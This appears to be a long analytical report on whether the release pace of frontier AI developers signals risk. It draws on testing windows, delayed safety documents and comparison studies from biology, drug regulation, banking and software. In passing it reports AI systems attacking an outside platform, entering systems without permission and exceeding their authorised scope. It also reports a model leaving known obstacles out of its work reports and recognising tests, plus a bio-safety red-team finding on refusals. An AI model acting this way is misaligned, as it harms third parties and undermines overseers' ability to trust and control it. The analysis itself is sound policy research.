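Product names don't reliably identify a developer's top model. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's top model in July 2026, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the November Sol as its model for everyday work and reserves the hardest projects for Astra. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that examines share prices around model releases, classifies releases by company instead. It counts 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as frontier releases and puts 36 by other developers in a separate group. This grouping is reasonable for studying investors, who react to well-known names, but it would exclude xAI and Alibaba from a study of frontier risk.

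### Capability gained per release

A short interval between releases means less if the new model is only slightly better than the old one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, is a rough measure of that improvement. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a gain of 17 points over five releases, or an average of 3.4 points per release. Counting GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex as well lowers the average to 2.4 points, although the total gain is the same.

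At 15 points a year, the gain is about 5 points over 126 days and less than 1 point over 21 days. Shorter intervals between releases can therefore mean that developers are dividing the same progress into smaller steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how outdated the models in academic studies are, uses the index for a similar reason. Counting the months since a model's release doesn't distinguish a developer's best model from a cheap one released on the same day.

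Splitting one large step into five small ones leaves Gan's step risk unchanged unless the developer learns something in between. It may also add risk, because each new version can have a fault in its safeguards, however small the gain. Suppose each index point adds 0.1 units of expected harm and each release adds another 0.2. A single 17-point release then adds 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9 units, while five releases covering the same 17 points add 1.7 + 1.0 = 2.7. The five releases would be safer only if what the developer learned between them reduced expected harm by more than 0.8 units.

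*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures pace with K_advance, the average number of months between a developer's improvements on a benchmark. For each developer and benchmark, it lists the results by date and keeps only those that beat the developer's previous best. If a company scores 40 in January, 38 in February, 55 in April and 60 in September, the February result doesn't count, the gaps are three and five months, and K_advance is 4. Because K_advance doesn't count releases, a company cannot lower it by renaming an old model or releasing one that is no better.

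| Developer | Median K_advance (months) | Mean K_advance (months) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 8 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 9 |

OpenAI is the fastest of the five by the median but fourth by the mean, because it went a long time without improving on a few benchmarks. Meta is last on both, partly because it has results on fewer benchmarks. OpenAI's median of 2.57 months is about 78 days, the same as its average interval in the release table. This match is partly coincidence, since the benchmark data run from 2023 to spring 2026.

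Calculating K_advance also requires deciding which data to leave out. Dave and colleagues dropped three benchmarks that received about four to six new results a month, many of them variants of one model or resubmissions by outsiders. They cut off three others at the point where the leading models stopped improving, because later results would have made developers look slow when the test had become too easy. K_advance gives a 0.2-point improvement the same weight as a 20-point one.

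Dave and colleagues built K_advance to set a reporting delay in a simulated AI market, but didn't test it against risk. In their simulation, a company's chance of an incident depends on its safety spending, market share, past incidents and any sanctions, but not directly on its pace. The only test they class under safety is Cybench, which measures how well a model can hack. If a developer's models improve quickly on it, they are becoming more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

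### How long testers have

The time between two releases does not measure how long anyone spent testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate the company's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should become more cautious as its models improved.

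The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could adapt its models for tasks such as making a biological weapon. These tests require special data, extra training and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", versions saved before the model was finished. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

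The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline somewhat. OpenAI described those six months as a time of making GPT-4 safer, so they included repairs as well as testing. Evaluators also had few ready-made tests to start from. Thirty testers working for six days put in the same 180 person-days as one tester working for six months. But adding testers can't speed up some of the work. An experiment that follows novices in a laboratory for eight weeks still takes eight weeks, and nobody can check a repair until the company has made it.

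One testing window in late 2026 is much better documented. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, published the dates of its testing in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access | 22 |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
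| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

In one test, SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to help disguise dangerous genetic sequences from the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's separate filters were switched off to see whether the model itself would refuse. Earlier models had refused every request, but the first version of Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so an ordinary user would probably have been blocked. The model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the filters or has permission to use the model without them.

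SecureBio took at most four days to find this fault, so a window of less than a week would have been long enough to find it. The repair could not have been checked in that time, because the updated version arrived a week after the preliminary findings. The length of the window also depends on which version is counted. SecureBio had some form of GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before release but the updated versions for only 11. A developer could truthfully claim three weeks of outside testing even if it changed the model on the last day.

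The episode also shows that safeguards can change a lot when capability rises only slightly. SecureBio found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities, which rose on some tests and fell on others. OpenAI saw a second weakening in its own tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company as saying it adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse after they became easier to jailbreak. An evaluator who skipped most tests because the new model was only slightly better than the last would have missed both problems.

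Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model, name other outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reports in its cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's about the models' ability to automate AI research. Naming a tester shows that someone outside the company looked at the model. Readers would learn much more if developers also published the dates of access and the versions tested, which every developer already knows and SecureBio's report includes.

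### Late and missing safety documents

The delay between a release and its safety documents is easy to measure, and it varied a good deal in 2025. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A company can therefore affect both its documentation record and its release pace by deciding which of its models count as frontier models.

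This delay was zero for OpenAI's 2026 flagships. The company dated the GPT-6 Astra card 3 September, the day of release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also appeared on release day. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so publishing on time may show only that a company obeys the law. A long delay is still a warning sign, but prompt publication no longer helps to distinguish the more careful developers from the rest.

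Missing documents are harder to count because someone has to notice that they are missing. The aggregator gentic.news, a weak source, repeats a complaint that OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, without publishing adequate risk assessments for them. OpenAI promotes these versions as more capable than the standard ones, so if the complaint is right, a system card for the standard model would describe a less dangerous product than the best one on sale.

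### Internal use and staged access

A model can create risk long before its release. Employees use it to write code and run experiments, a thief can copy it, and it can take harmful actions inside the developer's systems. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, the release record listed only Anthropic's older models, although the company's staff had one with much stronger hacking abilities.

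Long internal use can be cautious, since it gives a developer time to find faults while a few thousand people have access instead of millions. But during this period the developer also gains most from a model that can speed up research, and outsiders see least of the model. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That description doesn't show when a model inside the company first met the threshold. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

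SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover the period when a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy all three. A developer would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If regulators collected the date of first internal use, they could also calculate a pace from those dates. This would distinguish a company that used a model for four months before selling it from one that used it for a week, even if their release dates were the same.

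Even the release date is often a range of dates, and a single date for each model hides differences in who could use what. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It said it hoped to offer that level of capability to all its users eventually, if it developed strong enough safeguards. Fable 5, a successor with those safeguards, followed about two months later. Google let cyber defenders try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, before releasing it generally on 10 November. Anthropic also sells Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to organisations that pass its checks.

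Whether staged access reduces risk depends on whom it delays. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders who look for a substitute while a developer withholds its model. In the baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders need 1.43. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute. Immediate release would therefore give access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. It would also help opportunists who had no other way to get such a model, and that could easily outweigh the benefit to defenders.

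An early period for defenders is useful only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the probability of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early period in years. With Commey's λ of 0.95 and a two-month period, defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2) have a 26% chance of finishing in time, while those who need one month (μ = 12) have an 82% chance. All these rates are assumptions, but the value of a two-month delay depends heavily on how quickly defenders act.

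Open weights affect what a release date indicates about risk more than staged access does. When DeepSeek or Z.ai lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the company cannot recall the copies, and Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI can correct or withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. Two developers that each release a model every 80 days therefore take different risks if only one of them lets people download the weights. Alibaba does both, offering the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen4-Max.

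### Delays that companies don't choose

Sometimes a government decides when people can use a model. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. The release table gives Fable 5's release date as 9 June but doesn't show the suspension. An analyst who measured pace by the days a model was available would get a slower figure for Anthropic, but the slowdown would reflect the government's caution rather than the company's.

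A shortage of chips can also delay a release. A developer with more demand than compute, such as Anthropic, may postpone a large model or limit who can use it. Google offers Gemini 4 Carbon in its app only to subscribers on the AI Ultra plan, perhaps to ration capacity or simply to charge more. If releases speed up after a shortage ends, the developer's attitude to risk may not have changed.

Commercial trouble can also slow releases, so a long gap between models may mean only that a company had nothing good enough to sell. Meta released Muse Spark 368 days after Llama 4, the longest interval in the table, following a disappointing reception for Llama 4 and a reorganisation of its AI work. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ and gave Anthropic, which was releasing far more often, a C+.

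### Pauses and shelved models

Voluntary delays look like better evidence of caution, because a company that delays gives up time it could have used to get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed several delays in 2026.

| Delay | Reason | When the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks and holds a large run until 28 August | Stronger controls on training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | After an incident |
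| Anthropic suspends some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Its models had entered outside systems without permission during tests | After an incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | After training, before release |
| Anthropic delays the initial training of a new model by more than a month | Better protection against theft | Before training |

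Release dates alone would not reveal most of these delays. OpenAI's two-week pause covered some of GPT-6 Astra's own training, yet OpenAI released the model 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, its second-shortest interval in the table. The large run it held back until 28 August was for later versions. The training delay in Anthropic's S-1, reported by The Indian Express, may affect a release many months later, and a reader of the dates could not tell it from a delay caused by an ordinary technical problem.

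The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. A mid-October release would have split the 75-day interval before GPT-6.2 Astra into intervals of 42 and 33 days. In this case, the longer interval does correspond to a decision to avoid a known risk.

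It is less clear how much the extra weeks improved safety. According to passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its users' intentions. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass no matter how long testing lasts.

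It also matters why a company needed to pause. Suppose that company X spends six weeks building secure training systems before it starts a run. Company Y starts at once, has an incident, and then pauses for two weeks to build similar systems. Only Y has a pause on its record, so a count of pauses would make Y look more cautious, even though it exposed others to a danger that X avoided and finished four weeks earlier.

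By this reasoning, the delays that followed incidents are mostly evidence that earlier precautions were too weak, though they also show that the company was willing to accept a delay to correct a problem, which is better than carrying on. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model, although it had already trained a system that didn't stay within its limits. Anthropic's delay over theft protection came earliest and seems the most cautious of the four, but it also shows that the company's security had not kept up with its plans for the next model.

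Outsiders also hear only about the delays that companies disclose or journalists discover. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches agreed limits. Companies therefore increasingly use their own judgement about when to pause, and there may be no public rule to compare their decisions with. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December 2026 OpenAI had agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. Depending on their access, these evaluators might learn about runs that staff wanted to stop but managers allowed to continue.

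## Studies of speed and safety in science, medicine, banking and software

Frontier AI developers have disclosed too few serious incidents to test whether faster developers cause more harm. Other fields have decades of records, which researchers have used to compare how protein structures, drug approvals, bank loans and web browsers turned out when the work was done quickly or under pressure and when it was not.

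### Races to publish in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether scientists do worse work when they fear that a rival will publish first. The archive suits this test because it records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, and includes scores for how well the proposed shape fits the experimental evidence.

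Hill and Stein estimated each protein's "potential", meaning the citations a scientist could expect from solving its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism it comes from. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have teams racing to solve them. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality is normally distributed, that drop would move an average structure from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

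Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for size and complexity changed the results little. They then looked at structural genomics groups, which have less reason to hurry. These groups receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the cause, quality should fall with potential as much in these groups as in others. It fell less, which points to competition as the cause. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

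Speed was a weak signal, however. The two-month difference is only about 10% of the average completion time of 21 months. Potential and the year of deposit together account for less than 2% of the variation in completion time, while adding the identity of the lead scientist raises that to 49%. An outsider who ranked laboratories by speed would mostly learn which ones usually work fast. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, while the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. Their main comparisons also link speed and quality separately to potential, so they don't directly show that a quick project is a poor one.

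Hill and Stein measure technical errors in scientific results. Later teams corrected most of these errors by solving the same protein structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn since 1971. The errors were wasteful but recoverable, unlike the harms that matter most in AI.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, which was initially 12 months for standard drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, those that improve on existing therapies or treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

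*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later received a "black-box" warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or left the market for safety reasons, against 3% of the rest.

The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others had a serious problem. The near-deadline drugs were still three times as likely to have one, down from nearly five times in the original figures.

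Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with so few cases, a handful of disputed records could change that conclusion. If four of the 13 drugs had really gained approval outside the two-month window, the rates would be 9 of 84 (11%) and 15 of 230 (7%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

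A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. There was no such peak before the deadlines. The FDA had to meet its deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing fees, so it had much less reason to hurry a drug that was already late.

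Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs and found that approval near the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so rates of 15% and 5% correspond to an odds ratio of 3.35.) They thought evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the damage occurs late in a review, when staff settle the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks.

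In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this study also contained errors and left out obvious confounds. Using cleaned data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral.

Evidence from other countries supports the idea that pressure to finish can harm a review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from the US, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6% of them in December, about two and a half times the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, including Thanksgiving in the US and Lunar New Year in Asia. Formal deadlines can't explain this, because they run from the date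 of each application and differ between countries. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of the month or year.

Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reports of adverse effects in the US and Europe, even after Cohen and colleagues allowed for the disease, the year and other characteristics. They found no sign that December's drugs were more complicated or that companies timed their applications to get a lenient review. Counting reports is a weak way to measure harm, because popular drugs get more reports when more people take them. They also couldn't observe how much patients gained from earlier access, so they don't claim that the surges did more harm than good.

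### Why deadline pressure differs from speed

These studies compare drugs approved near a review deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. For a priority drug with a six-month deadline, the comparison group includes approvals in both month three and month nine. The studies therefore test whether a reviewer hurried to meet a date, which the length of the review alone doesn't show.

Among new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as the others, but those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many as those with longer reviews. The quick reviews probably included many drugs with clear evidence and few open questions, which reviewers could finish early without skipping anything. An analyst who used speed alone as a warning sign would have been suspicious of the group with fewer safety events.

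For an AI developer, the equivalent of a near-deadline approval is a release on a date that managers fixed before they had the test results. The date might come from a conference, a contract or a rival's expected launch. Release intervals can't identify such cases. Suppose two companies each release a model 60 days after their previous one. One finishes testing on day 40 and uses the remaining time for repairs, while the other gets its most worrying result on day 58 and releases anyway. Only the second resembles a near-deadline approval, and dated test reports and internal launch plans could reveal that.

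### Fast loan growth at banks

Outsiders can observe AI developers' growth more easily than their review times, and the developers' spending and revenue have multiplied within a few years. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz ranked listed US banks by how much their lending had grown over three years, using data from 1973 to 2014. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks did significantly worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The fast-growing banks' return on assets also fell, and they had to set aside more money for bad loans. Mergers did not explain the difference.

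A bank's growth can hide the losses it causes. Suppose that loans last three years and that 3% of them go bad, always in the third year. A steady bank makes 100 equal-sized loans a year, so it has 300 outstanding and 3 going bad, a loss rate of 1%. A fast-growing bank makes 100 loans in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. It also has 3 going bad, but out of 700 outstanding, so its loss rate is only 0.4% and it appears safer. Now suppose the bank accepted weaker borrowers to make those 400 loans, and 6% of them will go bad. Two years later, 24 of them do. If the bank has kept making 400 loans a year, it now has 1,200 outstanding and a loss rate of 2%.

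AI incident counts have a similar flaw if harms take time to appear. A developer that has just multiplied its users or deployed thousands of new agents may have a low incident rate per user because most of that use is recent. Researchers need to follow the users or systems added in each period, as a bank follows the loans it made in a given year.

Fahlenbrach and his co-authors think that banks, investors and analysts were too optimistic about the new loans. If so, fast growth was a sign that bankers had misjudged the risk, not that they had knowingly accepted more of it for more income. Outsiders can still treat fast growth as a warning. But the outcomes studied are losses to a bank and its shareholders, who had good reason to avoid them. A developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its own profits would be a poor measure of that harm.

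### Frequent releases of ordinary software

Software is the field closest to AI, and some evidence there suggests that faster releases do not reduce quality. In 2011 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, switched from releasing a major version every year or so to releasing one every six weeks. Khomh, Dhaliwal, Zou and Adams (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared versions before and after the change. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after a release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after a user opened it.

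After Mozilla shortened the interval between releases to six weeks, volunteers tested each change for about 12 weeks before it reached ordinary users, six in an early test version and six in a beta version. Mozilla ran these stages in parallel, with one batch of changes in beta while the next was in the early version. An outsider who used the release interval to estimate testing time would have got half the true figure. The study's main weakness is that it covers a single product before and after one policy change, so anything else that changed at Mozilla in those months could have affected the results.

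DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has collected evidence from far more organisations through annual surveys of people who work in software. It asks how often their teams deploy changes and what share of those changes cause a failure that needs immediate repair. In its 2024 report, DORA sorted teams into four groups.

| Group | How often the team deploys | Changes that cause a failure |
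|---|---|---|
| Elite | On demand, several times a day | 5% |
| High | Between once a day and once a week | 20% |
| Medium | Between once a week and once a month | 10% |
| Low | Between once a month and once every six months | 40% |

In DORA's survey, the fastest teams have the lowest failure rate and the slowest have the highest, which is evidence against a general rule that speed reduces quality. But the "medium" teams deploy less often than the "high" teams and have half their failure rate, so the relationship isn't consistent. DORA used both speed and failure rate to form the groups, which explains part of the contrast between the best and worst. The teams also reported their own results. Skilled, well-funded teams are likely to be both fast and reliable, and a team without those advantages might gain nothing by copying their pace.

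The same report found that teams using more AI had somewhat less stable software. DORA suggested this was because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so each release contains more changes. If so, the size of releases affects stability more than their frequency does.

### Why small, reversible changes can be safer

A simple calculation shows how frequent releases can reduce harm:

expected harm = expected number of faults × harm per day × days until someone undoes the fault

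Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault that does 10 units of harm a day. It can expect one fault whether it releases all the changes together or in 20 batches of five. But if a fault appears after a small release, the team has only five changes to check. If finding and undoing the fault takes one day with five changes and ten days with 100, the expected harm is 10 units with small releases and 100 with one large release.

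If nobody can undo the fault and it does harm for two years, the expected harm is 7,300 units either way. Small releases then help only if the team cancels the rest after the first failure. Their advantage depends on someone noticing the fault quickly, the team being able to reverse the change, and a small change having a small effect.

AI models that run on the developer's own computers sometimes meet these conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The fault was obvious to users, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. The company's own tests had not stopped the release, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

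A developer can't recall published weights, and withdrawing a model from its own servers doesn't retrieve a weapon recipe that a user has saved or data that an agent has stolen. The most serious faults may also be hard to notice, since a person who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it.

The assumption that small changes have small effects is also doubtful for AI. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from scoring only complete success, while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Smooth improvement is easier to forecast, but harm can still rise sharply, because many dangerous tasks succeed only if every step does. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. If three small releases raise the reliability of each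 step to 85%, 90% and 95%, the chance of completing the task rises to 20%, 35% and 60%. Each release improves reliability per step by five percentage points, but the last adds nearly three times as much danger as the first.

Safeguards can change abruptly too. A test version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost nearly all its refusals on one task without a clear gain in ability. The case for frequent releases therefore holds for AI products when the developer keeps control of the model, can restore an earlier version and watches for faults that users would not report. It is much weaker for models released with open weights and for abilities that do lasting harm the first time someone uses them.

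### Coding agents that change every few days

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this reasoning on coding agents. These AI products combine a language model with a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and controls what it can read. The study found that five well-known harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established programming tools averaged between 0.6 and 0.8 over the same period.

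Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks, so any difference in results had to come from the harness or from chance. They found no statistically significant improvement in the number of tasks solved, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens and calls to other programs, which makes each task more expensive.

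The project's automated checks missed every decline in quality that was documented in detail. Those checks test whether parts of the code work as intended, but these faults arose from interactions between the harness and the model. Ordinary software teams depend on such tests to make frequent releases safe, so their experience may not carry over to AI agents. Changes to how the harness passes information to the model were most often followed by a decline, while changes to the harness's security components seldom were.

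With only 50 tasks, the study can miss moderate changes. If a version solves half of them, its score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, although using the same tasks for every version makes comparisons between versions more precise. The study also doesn't compare Qwen Code with a harness that is updated less often, so the results don't show that Qwen Code would have improved more with fewer releases. Finally, the study measures whether an agent fixes bugs and at what cost, and an agent that fixes more bugs could well be more dangerous, because the same skill helps it break into computer systems.

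### Early and late releases on Hugging Face

Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, apply Hill and Stein's approach to AI models. On Hugging Face, developers take a published base model, adapt it and post the result as a derivative. Liu and colleagues analysed 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models from 2024. For each derivative, they recorded how many days after the base model it appeared, how many other derivatives of the same model appeared that week, and how many likes it had received by February 2026.

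After adjusting for downloads, Liu and colleagues found that a derivative model released on Hugging Face 100 days later than another had roughly 10% fewer likes. Models with twice as many competitors released in the same week had about 5% fewer. The crowding result matches what Hill and Stein would predict, but the timing result is the opposite, since in their theory a project that matures for longer should be better.

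The most likely explanation is that likes measure attention, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from technical quality and safety. They also measure time differently from Hill and Stein. In their data, a developer who adapts a ten-month-old model in one afternoon counts as having taken ten months. Older derivatives also had more time to collect likes. For a base model from January 2024, a derivative released immediately had about 25 months to collect them by February 2026, and one released a year later had about 13. This alone could produce some of the penalty for lateness.

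The study is good evidence that developers who want recognition have a reason to release early, which helps explain why they might race. It can't show whether racing makes models more dangerous. A derivative with its safeguards removed might be very popular, and if quality is measured by likes, the more hazardous model would be rated as better.

### When speed was a valid warning sign

Speed predicted poor results best when researchers compared similar work and knew why some of it was faster. Hill and Stein compared thousands of protein structures on the same scales, and some of the scientists who produced them had less reason to race. The drug studies compared approvals by the same agency under the same rules. Meta and Anthropic differ in staff, compute, products and much else, so comparing their release intervals has neither advantage. Comparing a hurried release with an unhurried one from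 the same developer would be closer to these studies.

A faster pace indicates more risk only if it also reduces checking. The scientists in Hill and Stein's survey experiment planned fewer quality checks when they expected competition, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect that FDA staff shortened their final discussions of labels and warnings. Mozilla moved to six-week releases but still gave each change two rounds of public testing, and Khomh and his co-authors found no significant increase in bugs. If an AI developer speeds up because automation runs the same tests in half the time, its pace is weak evidence of how cautious it is. A developer that cancels tests to meet a launch date is taking more risk, even if it releases only one model a year.

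A slow release may also be no safer than a fast one if its tests cannot find the fault. Extra weeks of the automated tests that Qwen Code's developers used would not have caught the declines that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found, because those tests checked for something else.

Hurried mistakes matter more when no one can correct them. Later scientists replaced poor protein structures, and software teams can restore the previous version, so in these fields speed mostly led to repeated work. When a drug injures a patient, the FDA changing the label later doesn't undo the injury. A fast pace is therefore more worrying when a developer publishes weights or adds a dangerous ability than when it adjusts the tone of a chatbot it can withdraw the same day.

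Finally, researchers had to wait years for the outcomes. Among the drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and that later had a safety event, the first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors followed banks for three years. Frontier developers often replace their best model within three months. By the time slow harms from one model become visible, people will have used several newer models, and it may be impossible to tell which release caused the harms.

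## Expert ratings, safety tests and incident reports

Some harms take years to appear, so analysts have to check compute, headcount and release pace against measures available now, such as expert ratings, laboratory tests and incident reports. None of these is fully independent of the companies. Raters rely mostly on what companies publish, developers pay some of the outside testers, and many incidents become public only because a company announces them.

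### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The Institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026, mainly from the companies' own publications, with some journalism and outside test results. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The Institute converted the letters to numbers,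 from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains for an overall score.

Anthropic's domain grades, for example, were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, presumably because the Institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to letters only for display.

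The table also includes scores from two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, the July 2025 edition and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade, 2026 | Change since Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
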